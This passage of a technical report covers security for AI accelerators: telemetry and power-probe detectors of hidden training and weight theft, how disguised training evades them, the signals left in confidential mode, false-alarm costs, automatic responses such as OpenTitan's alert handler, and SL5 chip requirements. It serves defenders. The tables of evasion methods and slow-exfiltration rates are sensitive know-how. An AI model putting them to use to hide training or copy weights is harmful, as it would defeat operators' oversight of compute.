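| Position | What it sees | Who could switch it off or falsify it | Evidence |
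|---|---|---|---|
| Host software | Utilisation, clocks, power, temperature, memory and PCIe traffic | Host administrator | Published tests on nine GPU models |
| Network card | Network traffic and operating-system records in unprotected host memory | Whoever manages the card | Vendor's claims, without test figures |
| Management controller | Temperature, power and equipment health | Whoever controls its firmware or network | No published detection test |
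| Security chip stacked on the accelerator | Sensors in individual parts of the chip | Its supplier, or someone who alters its firmware | Design proposals; the test used host software |
| Probe on the power cable | Changes in the GPU's current | Someone with physical access | Published test on one H200 |

### The stacked security controller

A security chip on top of the accelerator could track the workload more closely than any of the other monitors. *3D Guard-Layer* (Kurshan, Xie and Franzon, 2025) proposes one for edge devices such as cars and drones, which often can't rely on a remote security service. Vertical connections through the silicon would carry readings from activity, power, noise and heat sensors in individual blocks of the processor, whereas NVML gives only totals for the whole GPU.

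Benda, Kurshan and Franzon (2026), in *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller*, tested whether hostile work leaves a recognisable pattern in such readings. They ran six workloads on NVIDIA L40S GPUs for five minutes each and took 20 readings ten times a second. They didn't build the stacked chip and took the readings from NVML on the host, so the test doesn't show whether the controller would resist tampering.

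| Workload | Average power | Reported use of compute units | Compute clock | PCIe traffic sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 45 W | 0% | 0 to 1,755 MHz | – |
| Training | 349 W | 99.7% | 1,478 MHz | – |
| Inference | Below 90 W | 0% | 2,520 MHz | 627 KB/s |
| Imitation of cryptocurrency mining | 87 W | 0% | 2,422 MHz | 41 KB/s |
| Copying GPU memory to the host | 34 W | 0% | 210 MHz | 603 KB/s |
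| Rowhammer access pattern | 237 W | 100% | 2,520 MHz | 752 KB/s |

Power alone separates training and Rowhammer from the other four. PCIe traffic then separates mining from inference and copying. Inference and copying sent almost equal amounts of PCIe traffic, but they differed in clock speed and power, with copying drawing less power than an idle GPU.

Benda and colleagues conclude that these differences allow accurate classification, but they report no accuracy or false-positive rate. Their evidence is that the six workloads occupy different areas on a graph. This is much weaker evidence than results from testing a detector on new recordings, especially because the readings from the first 30 seconds of training overlap with those from inference.

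Some of the readings are also hard to explain. The mining program ran the same matrix multiplication as the training program, yet the GPU showed no activity and drew only a quarter as much power. Benda and colleagues attribute this to different scheduling. The program may instead not have been running properly, or NVML may have been reading another GPU.

The copying figures are also inconsistent. The program was meant to copy one gigabyte repeatedly, but at 603 kilobytes a second a single copy would take 28 minutes, and the whole test lasted five. Either the counter missed most of the traffic or the copying didn't run as intended. The Rowhammer program imitated an attack's access pattern but caused no recorded memory errors, so the test didn't show that the attack worked. Operators should test these patterns before using them to set alarms.

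Benda and colleagues admit that counters and sensors may miss quiet attacks, including slow theft of data and hidden backdoors. They expect other parts of the controller to catch these attacks, but do not test this. Missing slow theft is serious because an attacker could copy 400 gigabytes of weights in about 11 hours at 10 megabytes a second, using only a thousandth of a 10-gigabyte-a-second PCIe link. This would be hard to see in the GPU's power use or in the PCIe traffic of a busy server. Limiting how much data can leave the building is a better defence because it works even if nobody recognises the theft.

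### Training disguised as other work

Rahman and Tajdari tested their detector against 20 families of evasion. They first trained it only on ordinary workloads, then added examples of disguised training over five rounds. They also left out one family at a time and tested the detector on it to simulate a new kind of evasion.

| Method of evasion | Detected after seeing only ordinary work | Detected after seeing other disguises |
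|---|---|---|
| Slowing or interrupting the training | 6 to 96% | 59 to 100% |
| Using less memory, or imitating other work | 0 to 91% | 80 to 100% |
| Hiding training among inference | 52 to 60% | 87 to 100% |
| Combining methods on one GPU, with up to 95% idle time | 19 to 100% | 98 to 100% |
| Spreading the disguise over several GPUs | 72 to 100% | 99.6 to 100% |
| Studying the detector's inner workings | Not tested | 43 to 87% |

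The average for unseen families was 92.2 per cent. Familiarity with disguises helps, so an operator who records only honest work should expect the much lower rates in the middle column. Training across several GPUs was the easiest to detect, which is encouraging because large models need many GPUs, but the tests used at most eight.

The last row describes an attacker with a copy of the detector. In one version, the attacker ran the copy alongside the job, trained only while it estimated the probability of training at below 30 per cent, and switched to other work when the estimate rose. Such methods evaded the previous round's detector up to 94 per cent of the time. Rahman and Tajdari compare this to a developer infiltrating the regulator, but they have released their classifier publicly, so anyone who uses it unchanged gives attackers the same advantage.

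They argue that physics gives the defender an advantage. Training a model on a piece of text takes about three times as much computation as running the model on it, because working out how to change the weights takes twice as much as producing the answer. The attacker can't avoid using this energy. But the monitor measures only power, not how much text the GPU has processed. An attacker who trains on text at a third of the speed at which an inference service processes it could draw roughly the same power. The energy requirement therefore limits how much hidden training an attacker can do, but doesn't necessarily expose it.

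Gargiulo and Kulp tested a monitor that doesn't depend on the host. They clamped a current probe around the power cable of one H200 and recorded ten million readings a second for five seconds at a time. The probe measures only changes in the current, so the detector used repeating patterns in the current instead of total power. It separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on language models it hadn't seen. Almost all the useful signal was below 20 kilohertz, and accuracy was still 95 per cent at 38,000 readings a second, so a cheaper recorder might be enough.

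They then disguised training as inference in four ways. The table shows the detection rates and how much slower the disguised training ran than an ordinary full fine-tune, measured on four of the models.

| Disguise | Detected after seeing only ordinary work | Detected after seeing the other disguises | Loss of training speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting each weight update into pieces | 100% | 100% | 28 to 56% |
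| Slowing the GPU down | 74 to 92% | 100% | 39 to 42% |
| Mixing training with inference | 80 to 100% | 99 to 100% | 48 to 56% |
| Mixing LoRA training with inference | 30 to 74% | 48 to 88% | 34 to 69% |

Mixing LoRA training with inference was the hardest disguise to detect in both studies. LoRA changes few weights, so updating them took up only about 1 per cent of the recording. A thief who wants to remove the safety training from a stolen model could probably accept losing half the training speed, though a developer racing to build a frontier model could hardly do so.

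An extra rule raised detection of disguised LoRA to at least 98 per cent. A GPU's current dips briefly when it updates weights, because memory speed limits that work, and the rule looks for a deep dip of this kind. Because Gargiulo and Kulp set the rule's threshold to avoid any false alarms on their recordings of ordinary work, the lack of false alarms there proves little about new work.

The inference recordings also covered only the reading of prompts, not the writing of answers. Memory speed usually limits the writing of answers too, so a real inference service might produce similar dips. The rule needs testing on such a service before anyone relies on it. The probe also needs protection from tampering, and someone has to install it in the building.

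The telemetry detector's overall accuracy is 98.2 per cent, and the figure for unseen disguises is 92.2 per cent. Gargiulo and Kulp mistakenly treat 98.2 per cent as the average for unseen disguises when they compare their results with the telemetry study.

### What confidential mode leaves for a monitor

Confidential mode switches off the GPU's performance counters to protect the customer's work, leaving fewer signals for monitoring. *NVBleed* (2025), a study of attacks through NVLink, gives the example of a counter that records how many bytes a GPU receives from other GPUs. A defender could use it to notice weights going to the wrong place, but it could also help a spy learn about the model.

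Nertney and Mandakolathur add that the mode disables JTAG, a hardware debugging connection. NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* also rule out its Nsight profiling tools in Protected PCIe mode, the Hopper option for eight GPUs.

| Signal | Available in confidential mode? |
|---|---|
| Performance counters, including those for NVLink | No |
| Detailed profiling of GPU programs | No |
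| CUDA event timers | Unreliable; they can give negative times |
| GPU's global clock and total output over time | Yes |
| Calls from the CPU to the GPU driver | Yes, through system-call tracing |
| Power and utilisation | Yes, in tests on the B200 |
| PCIe traffic | Uncertain |
| Health readings through the BMC | Basic readings only |
| Current in the power cable | Yes, because the probe is outside the GPU |

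The entries on timers, tracing, power and utilisation come from *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. The entry on PCIe traffic is uncertain because the counter's name in NVIDIA's *DCGM Exporter Metrics*, a list of the readings its monitoring software exports, marks it as a profiling metric. NVIDIA also warns there that selecting a reading doesn't guarantee the GPU will supply it. A buyer should check this counter in particular, because Benda and colleagues relied on PCIe traffic to tell several workloads apart.

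Most of the remaining readings are available only to software inside the CVM, where the GPU driver runs. A model's owner can use them to monitor their own machine, unless an intruder has taken over the CVM. A cloud provider outside the CVM has only health readings, network traffic and electrical measurements.

Even a provider who trusts the software in the CVM may not get a full account of what the GPU is doing. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) points out that confidential mode doesn't guarantee an accurate record of how a GPU's resources are used. It suggests that a verifier send the GPU small tasks, called puzzles, which should take longer to answer if the GPU is busy with other work. A delay could expose hidden activity, but it wouldn't by itself show what the activity was.

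Owners should also record a new baseline of normal work after switching on confidential mode. The B200 study found that GPUs sometimes used less energy in that mode because encryption left them waiting for data. A detector calibrated without confidential mode could misinterpret that drop.

### Why most alarms are false

Real attacks are rare and checks are frequent, so even an excellent detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose an operator checks 100,000 accelerators once a minute, and the detector wrongly flags one harmless check in a million. Suppose also that there is one real attack a day, which the detector has a 90 per cent chance of catching. Under these assumptions, the detector would raise about 144 false alarms a day and catch at most one attack.

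*checks per day = 100,000 × 1,440 = 144 million*

*false alarms per day = 144 million ÷ 1 million = 144*

*real share of alarms = 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 144) = 0.6%*

Staff would have to investigate about 160 false alarms for every attack they found. Even if they caught every attack, they would still have to investigate 144 false alarms for each one.

The published detectors perform far worse than this. With Rahman and Tajdari's false-positive rate of 3.06 per cent, the same data centre would get 4.4 million false alarms a day. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more attacks.

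Their test, with only 26,496 windows, was also too small to establish a false-alarm rate of one in a million. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is that low, an operator needs about three million independent checks of harmless work with no false alarms. A thousand GPUs would produce that many checks in about two days, but many would come from the same jobs and so wouldn't be independent. A useful trial would have to last much longer and cover many kinds of work.

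The operator can greatly reduce false alarms by raising an alarm only when two detectors agree. If the second detector also catches 90 per cent of attacks, and its misses are unrelated to those of the first, both will flag 81 per cent of attacks. The number of false alarms depends on how often the second detector also flags the harmless workloads that the first one flags.

| How often the second detector repeats a false alarm | False alarms per day | Real alarms per day | Share that are real |
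|---|---|---|---|
| No second detector | 144 | 0.90 | 0.6% |
| Half the time | 72 | 0.81 | 1.1% |
| One time in 100 | 1.44 | 0.81 | 36% |
| One time in 1,000 | 0.144 | 0.81 | 85% |

The last row applies if the second detector wrongly flags one harmless check in 1,000 and its mistakes are independent of the first one's. The operator would then get about one false alarm a week. If both detectors react to the same harmless events, the second prevents almost no false alarms.

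Power and temperature are a poor pair of checks because a GPU that draws more power also gets hotter. A software update could change both, along with the PCIe traffic, on thousands of GPUs at once. A better second check would use a different kind of evidence, such as the network card's record of outgoing data or the operator's list of approved jobs. A GPU that appears to be training when the list shows only inference deserves attention, particularly if the server is also sending an unusual amount of data.

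Requiring several detectors to agree before raising an alarm can't easily make up for a high false-positive rate. If each detector wrongly flags 3.06 per cent of harmless checks, six independent ones would have to agree to match the last row of the table. Six independent signals would be hard to find on one GPU, and confidential mode removes some of the candidates. An attacker would also need to fool only one of the detectors to prevent the alarm.

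## Choosing an automatic response to an alarm

An operator may have only seconds to stop a real attack. But most alarms are false, so a drastic response to every alarm could do more harm than the attacks. A sensible plan starts with responses that are easy to reverse and uses permanent ones only when the evidence is strong.

### Nine responses in order of severity

The speeds in this table are rough estimates.

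| Response | Typical trigger | Speed | What it stops | Can the operator undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log the event | Any unusual reading | Immediate | Nothing by itself | Nothing to undo |
| Correct the error | One flipped bit | During the memory read | That error | Nothing to undo |
| Repeat the computation | A failed check on a result | Milliseconds to seconds | A wrong answer reaching the user | Nothing to undo |
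| Isolate the job | Unexpected traffic or hidden training | About a second | Theft over the network | Yes |
| Reset and scrub the accelerator | Altered weights or an uncorrectable memory error | Seconds, plus time to reload | Any program running on the chip | The owner can reload the weights, but other contents are lost |
| Restore firmware | A failed firmware measurement | Minutes | Malicious firmware that survives a reset | Yes, by reinstalling |
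| Withdraw keys | Failed attestation or a stolen key | By the next key request | Future loading of the model | Yes |
| Zeroise | An opened case or a cut sensor wire | Microseconds | Use of anything those keys protect | Only if another copy of the keys exists |
| Disable the chip | Proven tampering that nobody can repair | Hours, including an investigation | All further use | No |

Correcting a bit or repeating a calculation takes so little time and computation that the operator can do it every time. The event still belongs in the log, because a rising count of corrected errors can be an early sign of Rowhammer.

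The more severe responses work best in combination, and not always in the order of the table. If someone seems to be stealing weights, the operator should first cut the server's network connection, then set the key broker to refuse the server's requests, and then reset the server. If the broker still accepts the server's requests after the restart, it will release the model key again.

Withdrawing keys does not remove the plaintext weights already in HBM; only the reset does. If a thief has copied the model key itself, the owner must also re-encrypt the stored weights with a new key. Re-encryption doesn't protect encrypted files the thief took earlier, because the old key still decrypts them.

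Whether zeroisation is reversible depends on which key is erased. Session keys and the model key can be replaced, because the CVM and GPU create new session keys at every start and the broker keeps its own copy of the model key. But a GPU that erased the identity key burned into it could never attest again, so it could no longer be used for confidential work.

### How OpenTitan's alert handler works

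OpenTitan is an open-source design for a small security chip that can act as a root of trust. Its alert handler is a circuit that collects alarms from the rest of the chip and can act on them even if an attacker has taken over the processor. OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation* for the handler describes the process:

1. A part of the chip, such as the AES engine, detects a fault. It signals the handler over a pair of wires that should always carry opposite values. If they don't, the handler treats the mismatch as another alert.
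2. The handler looks up which of four classes, A to D, the alert belongs to. It sends the processor an interrupt, a signal to stop and deal with the problem.
3. The handler adds one to that class's counter. It can also start a timer.
4. Software can fix the problem and clear the interrupt. If the timer runs out first, or the counter passes its limit, escalation begins.
5. Escalation has up to four phases, each with its own length and action.
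6. Software can cancel the escalation partway through, unless someone has locked that option. After the last phase, OpenTitan requires a chip reset to clear the handler's state.

In one of OpenTitan's examples, the counter's limit is 15, so escalation begins at the sixteenth alert. The four phases last 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 clock cycles. At an assumed 100 megahertz, the whole sequence would take about 11 milliseconds.

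OpenTitan's *Mask ROM Shutdown Module* suggests a much faster policy for faults during startup. The first serious alert triggers escalation without waiting for software. The handler sends an interrupt that software can't switch off, wipes secrets, disables the chip's main functions (a "virtual scrap" state) and resets the chip. With the suggested settings, the wipe begins after about two cycles and the reset after about 22, which is roughly a fifth of a microsecond at 100 megahertz.

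| Class | Meaning | Alerts in a production chip | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The chip can't start | 20, including faults in encryption and key management | Shut down; later software can't change this |
| B | Intrusion | 1, a memory integrity error | Shut down; later software can change this |
| C | Malfunction | 25, including faults from the sensor controller | None |
| D | Recoverable error | 10 | None |

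By default, 35 of the 56 alerts trigger no automatic action until software that runs later assigns one. This avoids needless shutdowns, but it means buyers can't assume that a chip that raises an alarm also responds to it. OpenTitan's *Alert Handler Technical Specification* suggests grouping alerts by how likely they are, how important they are to security and how often they go off falsely. The same approach would suit a data centre.

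Virtual scrap lasts only until the next power cycle, according to OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation* for the life-cycle controller, the circuit that decides which functions are available. The key manager's contents are lost, but the chip can start normally again because it doesn't record the scrap state in its one-time-programmable memory. Two redundant signals trigger the state, so blocking one does not prevent it.

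The handler also checks that nobody has disabled its alarms. It sends test pings at random intervals and raises an alert if a circuit doesn't respond. OpenTitan says the pings come every few microseconds, but its timer settings imply one about every 31,000 cycles, or 0.3 milliseconds at 100 megahertz. Only half of the pings go to alert circuits, so with 64 such circuits to test, each would wait about 40 milliseconds on average between pings.

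The circuits that carry out the response monitor pings from the handler. If the pings stop for too long, the circuits act on their own, so an attacker who silences the handler triggers the shutdown.

### Restoring altered firmware

A reset doesn't remove malicious firmware that the attacker has written to permanent storage. *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2018; NIST SP 800-193) describes how to protect firmware from unauthorised changes, detect changes that happen anyway, and recover from them quickly and securely.

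According to AMI, which sells server firmware, a machine can earn three labels. A "Protected" machine blocks unauthorised changes but may not be able to repair its firmware. A "Recoverable" machine detects corruption and repairs it. A "Resilient" machine meets all the guidelines. Each label requires every critical device to qualify, so if the accelerators count as critical, one that can't recover its firmware prevents the whole server from being labelled "Recoverable" or "Resilient".

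Recovery needs a clean copy that the attacker couldn't reach, and a trusted component to install it. On an NVIDIA GPU, reinstalling a clean driver also replaces the system processor's firmware because, according to Gu and colleagues, the firmware normally comes with the driver, which supplies it again at startup. The VBIOS is stored on the GPU, so someone has to rewrite it there. In both cases, the operator should install a current version and attest the machine before the broker trusts it again.

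### Erasing keys when someone opens the case

FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the devices and software that hold and use encryption keys. Its physical requirements have four levels, summarised here from AMD's *Physical Security* (2024) and a table by the testing laboratory atsec (2019).

| Level | Physical protection | Response to tampering |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components | None |
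| 2 | Opaque covering that shows signs of tampering | None; an inspector has to notice |
| 3 | Strong enclosure that resists probes through its openings | Erase unprotected keys at once if someone tampers with a cover or door |
| 4 | Sensors around the entire enclosure | Erase keys if someone tampers with any part of it |

Levels 3 and 4 also address attackers who overheat a device or change its voltage to make it fail. At Level 3, the maker can either build in protection or show by testing that the device stays secure outside its normal temperature and voltage ranges. Level 4 requires built-in protection, including measures against deliberately induced faults.

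The standard requires a module to erase keys and similar secrets, but not model weights, so an AI server with a certified security chip won't necessarily wipe its HBM. Erasing the keys would make encrypted files and link traffic useless to the intruder but leave the plaintext weights in the HBM. Overwriting 80 gigabytes at an H100's full memory speed would take about 27 milliseconds. That is faster than someone could lift the lid, but the server would need reserve power in case the intruder had unplugged it first.

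A server isn't certified just because one of its components is. AMD sells a tamper monitor, SecMon, for one of its reprogrammable chips. It can watch the debugging port and erase a stored key, but the equipment maker has to build it into the system and supply the enclosure.

Some devices lock themselves when they detect tampering. Thales' *Tamper Protection* describes a hardware security module, a dedicated device for storing keys, that stays locked until an authorised person clears the alarm or someone resets the module. Locking is easier to recover from than erasure, but an attacker who gets past the lock may still find the secrets inside.

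### What NVIDIA GPUs do on reset

NVIDIA's patents describe a suitable response to a compromised GPU. Gu and colleagues report that the secure processor can trigger a soft reset, which deletes all session keys and wipes the GPU's memory before that memory becomes visible on the system bus. A host that resets the GPU to get past the firewall should therefore find no data in the GPU's memory.

The same protection should apply if the host turns off confidential mode, because that change takes effect only at the next reset. But a patent is weak evidence of what a product does, and the researchers didn't test whether a reset leaves the memory empty.

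They also don't describe any tamper sensor that starts the reset, so an operator would have to connect the alarm to the reset with other software or hardware. The workstation cards in the Rowhammer tests automatically stop every program after an uncorrectable memory error, but GPUThor took over the host before that happened.

### What false alarms cost

Suppose an operator halts a job on 10,000 accelerators for 30 minutes, at $3 per accelerator-hour:

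*10,000 × 0.5 hours × $3 = $15,000*

The data centre in the previous section's example has 100,000 accelerators and 144 false alarms a day. If each false alarm halted a job of this size, the cost would be $2.16 million a day. The halts would total 72 hours across ten such jobs, so each job would be idle for 30 per cent of the day. The cost would double if each job saved its progress only once an hour, because a sudden halt would then also destroy half an hour of work on average.

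Isolating one server with eight accelerators for the same time costs only $12. This works well for inference, where other servers can take over the requests. In training, the accelerators exchange results at every step, so removing one server stops the whole job until a spare replaces it. If that takes five minutes, each false alarm costs about $2,500.

A response is worth its cost if:

*loss it prevents × share of alarms that are real > cost of the response*

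With one real attack a day, 0.6 per cent of alarms are real. If each halt costs $15,000, halting on every alarm breaks even when stopping a real attack prevents a loss of $2.4 million. Real attacks may be much rarer, so the last column assumes one a year, with a detector that catches 90 per cent of attacks and the same number of false alarms.

| Response to every alarm | Cost of each false alarm | Cost per day | Loss each attack must threaten to justify it |
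|---|---|---|---|
| Halt the whole job for 30 minutes | $15,000 | $2.16 million | $876 million |
| Replace one server in a training job | $2,500 | $360,000 | $146 million |
| Isolate one inference server for 30 minutes | $12 | $1,728 | $0.7 million |

On these assumptions, a year of halting whole jobs would cost more than RAND's figures for training GPT-4 or Gemini Ultra, while isolating single servers would be cheap. But if a second, independent detector cuts false alarms to about one a week, halting a whole job is worthwhile when the threatened loss is about $1 million.

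### How a response can backfire

Attackers can set off alarms on purpose. If a cloud provider halted a 10,000-GPU cluster whenever one GPU showed signs of attack, a customer could rent one GPU for $3 an hour, trigger an alarm every 30 minutes and waste $30,000 of GPU time every hour. The provider should therefore limit the response to the customer and server that caused the alarm wherever possible. A counter like OpenTitan's helps filter out stray alarms, but an attacker who knows its limit can stay just below it.

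A cap on automatic isolation, such as 1 per cent of servers an hour, would prevent false alarms from shutting down the whole data centre. But it would also give an attacker a reason to use up the cap with decoys before attacking the real target, so someone needs to look at the alarms immediately once they reach the cap.

Resetting an accelerator can destroy the evidence of what happened, because the altered weights, the attacker's program and the page tables are lost when the GPU wipes its memory. An operator can preserve the evidence by disconnecting the server and copying the GPU's memory before the reset. At about 10 gigabytes a second, the loading rate measured on the B200, copying 80 gigabytes would take eight seconds. The copy contains the model, so it needs encryption too. In confidential mode, only software inside the CVM can make the copy, so a cloud provider should warn the model's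 owner before resetting the GPU.

OpenTitan preserves a smaller record, called a crash dump. The handler freezes a snapshot of the alert's cause, its counters and the current phase. Otherwise, further alerts set off by wiping secrets and disabling circuits could hide the original one. OpenTitan recommends keeping the snapshot in a part of the chip that stays powered. AI accelerators would benefit from a similar record, since a short list of causes reveals far less about a model than a copy of the accelerator's memory would.

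An attacker who controls the system that carries out the response can suppress alarms or shut down every server. Many operators would use the BMC as this system, despite its record of security flaws. It is safer if the response system can isolate machines and request that the broker withhold keys, but cannot release keys or read memory. A compromise could then cause an outage but wouldn't by itself expose the weights.

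OpenTitan's rule that silence triggers a response has a drawback when applied to many servers. If every server erased its keys after losing contact with a central monitor, a broken network cable could shut down a whole room. Refusing new keys until contact returns would be a better default for a server. Erasure makes more sense when a sensor on the machine itself detects tampering.

No response can bring back data that has already left the building. The table shows how much of a 400-gigabyte model leaves before the operator isolates the server.

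| Delay before isolation | Leaving at 1 gigabyte a second | Leaving at 10 megabytes a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1 GB (0.25%) | 10 MB (0.0025%) |
| 1 minute | 60 GB (15%) | 600 MB (0.15%) |
| 15 minutes | The whole model | 9 GB (2.25%) |

A limit on outgoing traffic gives a person time to investigate an alarm, but it doesn't protect a 32-byte key, which fits in a single network packet.

### Human approval or machine speed

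People can use information that a detector doesn't have. They may know that a customer has just installed a new model, that a technician is repairing the server, or that the same alarm has gone off on every machine since a software update. Their judgement is most valuable before an irreversible step. A person's response is also harder for an attacker to predict than a fixed rule.

But people are slow, and a stream of false alarms makes them careless. If each of the 144 daily false alarms takes ten minutes to investigate, investigating them all takes 24 hours of work a day. A tired analyst may approve every request or dismiss them all, and neither is better than an automatic rule.

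Some attacks leave no time for approval. GPUThor needed less than a millisecond after the memory error, so only hardware could have stopped it. An intruder can also install an interposer before the guards arrive. If someone opens the case, automatically erasing the keys is the better choice, as long as the owner has another copy.

For most other alarms, the operator can combine the two approaches. The system immediately isolates the server, withholds further keys and saves the evidence. A person then has a fixed time to reconnect the server or approve a reset. OpenTitan's timer likewise gives software time to deal with an alert before escalation begins.

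The operator also has to decide what the system does if nobody responds. Keeping one inference server isolated overnight does little harm, so the system can leave it isolated until someone does. The system should not halt a large training job because an analyst missed a message, unless a second kind of evidence supports the alarm. Permanently disabling a chip should always need approval, preferably from two people, because the operator loses nothing by leaving an isolated chip switched off until a decision is made.

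### The missing test of the whole chain

No public test on an AI accelerator appears to cover everything from the first sign of an attack to a completed response. The studies of power, temperature and traffic stop once the detector has classified the workload. BARE-AI comes closest because it also attempts a repair, but it doesn't isolate the machine, reset it or withdraw its keys.

OpenTitan has published code for testing part of such a chain of responses on its own chip. The test in OpenTitan's *Software APIs* configures an alert to trigger an interrupt, then the scrap state and then a reset. But a small security chip has no model weights in HBM to wipe and no training job to interrupt. There is therefore still no public measurement of how long an accelerator takes to finish wiping its memory after an alarm, which determines how much an attacker can take.

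## Specifying and testing the defences before buying or making chips

Operators can add monitors and change alarm responses after they buy an accelerator, but they can't add circuits. The circuits are final at tapeout, when the maker sends the design to the factory. Firmware updates can repair some faults, but they can't fix the memory encryption that TEE.fail exploited or add tamper sensors to a finished package. Anyone who wants such features has to ask for them before engineers finish designing the chip.

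### Why buyers have to ask years ahead

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in 2025, wants AI companies to be able to reach RAND's top security level by 2028 or 2029, and to make the switch within six months of deciding to. A company could change its access rules in six months, but it couldn't develop a new accelerator in that time, so its chips would need the right features before it knew whether it would use them.

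The task force's draft standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, therefore concentrates on measures with long lead times. Under the draft, buyers should give chip makers their requirements during the architecture and design phases, and include in purchase contracts both those requirements and the right to test the chips before accepting them. Main contractors should pass the same terms on to their subcontractors.

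Even buyers who ask early may not get an answer. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that so few companies make AI hardware that buyers have little bargaining power. A maker would probably ignore a small buyer with its own list of demands, but it might respond to several large buyers citing the same public list. Those buyers should put features that need new circuits at the top of the list, because the maker can add the others later through firmware.

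### The SL5 list and how NVIDIA's chips compare

The SL5 draft is an overlay, meaning it adds instructions to an existing standard, in this case NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue of security controls. Each control has a code that a buyer can cite in a contract. The accelerator requirements apply inside Weight Enclaves, the isolated networks where a company keeps its most valuable models.

| Requirement and control | What the accelerator must do | Hopper | Blackwell |
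|---|---|---|---|
| Root of trust, SC-28(3) | Keep its identity and keys where the host can't read them | Meets | Meets, according to NVIDIA |
| Memory isolation, SC-49 | Block the host from sensitive memory, under the accelerator's own control | Partly; depends on the CPU | Partly; depends on the CPU |
| Link encryption, SC-8(1) | Encrypt all traffic between accelerators and detect changes to it | Lacks | Meets, for up to 8 GPUs |
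| Boot and firmware checks, SI-7(9) and SI-7(10) | Run only firmware the maker has signed, and store it in protected hardware | Partly; the host supplies some firmware | Probably the same |
| Code checks, SI-7(15) | Run only signed programs, and only in combinations that can't leak data | Partly; depends on the CPU and ignores combinations | Partly, for the same reasons |
| Attestation, IA-3 | Prove its identity and firmware to a remote owner, and its identity to other accelerators, without relying on the host | Partly; remote attestation works | Partly; remote attestation works |
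| Tamper protection, SR-9 and SR-9(1) | Protect every place where data is in plaintext, including the compute cores | Lacks | Lacks |

Thiergart and colleagues assess only Blackwell's memory isolation and code checks. The other entries are provisional because they are based on comparing Thiergart and colleagues' wording with NVIDIA's documents and with Gu and colleagues' analysis of the H100.

The firmware entry is marked "partly" because the host supplies some of the H100's firmware each time the chip starts, while the draft calls for protected storage. The attestation entry is marked "partly" because NVIDIA's public documents don't clearly show that GPUs can authenticate each other without the host's help.

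Rubin is missing from the table because no one has independently tested it. The draft doesn't assess Google's or Amazon's accelerators either, so customers who rent them will have to ask those companies the same questions. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether any accelerator will meet all the requirements in time.

### Removing the CPU from the trusted parts

The first main gap is that Blackwell depends on the CPU, and attacks such as DDRop have broken the CPU's protection. The SL5 draft would require the accelerator to enforce its own isolation, even against a host administrator.

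Ascend-CC, the research design that the draft cites, does this on Huawei's Ascend accelerators. Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, in *GuardAIn*, describe a later version of it. They modified the firmware of an Ascend 910A so that the owner of the model and the owner of the data have to trust only the accelerator:

1. The accelerator starts with signed firmware and attests itself. It then sets up separate encrypted channels with the model's owner and the data's owner, who don't have to trust each other.
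2. The host copies the encrypted model and data into the accelerator's memory.
3. The accelerator removes the host's access to that memory, and only then decrypts the contents.
4. It checks the list of tasks the host has submitted, so that the host can't slip in an extra one that copies out the weights.
5. It runs the model, encrypts the results and gives the host access to them.

The order of steps 3 and 5 matters, because the host could read plaintext if the accelerator decrypted data or restored access too soon. Thiergart and colleagues require this order.

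| Job | Model | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Inference, 2,000-token input | GPT-Neo, 125 million weights | 0.91% |
| Inference, 2,000-token input | Llama3-ChatQA-1.5, 8 billion weights | 0.028% |
| Training | NanoGPT, 162 million weights | 0.16% |
| Training | ResNet-152, an image network | 0.0003% |

The overhead is low because, as on NVIDIA's GPUs, the accelerator computes on plaintext. The larger language model probably lost less performance because it does far more computation per encrypted input. The inference figures exclude one-time session setup.

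These results don't show what the overhead would be for a frontier model. The Ascend 910A has 32 gigabytes of memory, which isn't enough to run a 13-billion-weight model on inputs longer than about 2,000 tokens. A frontier model would need many accelerators and encrypted links between them, and on NVIDIA's GPUs those links account for much of the overhead.

GuardAIn also serves only one customer per accelerator, and its threat model leaves out side channels and denial of service. Dhar and colleagues say the design would also work on GPUs and TPUs, which run tasks in a similar way, but their prototype is for one Huawei chip. Most of them work for Huawei, which could give them access to the firmware. Outsiders couldn't install modified firmware on an NVIDIA GPU, which accepts only firmware signed by NVIDIA.

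### Permitted operations that leak data together

The second gap is that an attacker can combine harmless operations to steal data. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack. Suppose an accelerator allows signed programs to multiply an input by a layer's weights and to return a result. A service needs both operations:

*output = W × input*

An attacker who can run one layer by itself and choose its input can recover the layer's weight matrix *W* one column at a time. An input with a 1 in the first position and zeros everywhere else produces the first column, and moving the 1 to the next position produces the next column. Recovering every weight in a layer with 4,096 inputs takes 4,096 requests, and the accelerator runs only signed code throughout.

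One remedy is for the firmware to accept only an approved sequence of operations, as GuardAIn does when it checks the task list. The attack above would fail because the approved sequence runs all the layers before returning anything. The other remedy is to merge the operations into one large program (a fused kernel) and verify that it can't leak data. A company can do this without the chip maker's help, but it makes the software more complicated.

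Both remedies suit a service that runs the same model all day. Training and research are harder, because the programs change often and each new one would need approval before it runs. Some researchers also need to read the values inside a model to understand how it works. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether either remedy is feasible for such work.

### How the other standards compare

The Foundation for American Innovation reviewed the most widely used security standards in February 2026 and found that none was designed for AI training. It recommended overlays on proven standards, and the SL5 draft took that approach a month later. The Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry group that shares designs for data-centre hardware, and ETSI, a European standards body, have also published requirements.

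| Document | Scope | Force | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL5 standard | Frontier AI systems that states may attack | Voluntary; a buyer can make it binding by contract | Preliminary draft 0.1, March 2026 |
| NIST SP 800-239 | Computing equipment and software in AI data centres | Voluntary outside the US government | First public draft; comments closed on 25 September |
| OCP S.A.F.E. | Audits of data-centre hardware and firmware | Voluntary; sets no pass mark | In use since 2023 |
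| OCP S.O.L.I.D. | Security requirements for each type of device | Voluntary; buyers can demand it | Version 1.0, January 2026 |
| ETSI TS 104 033 | AI platforms in data centres and at the edge | Voluntary unless a contract or law refers to it | Published in 2026 |
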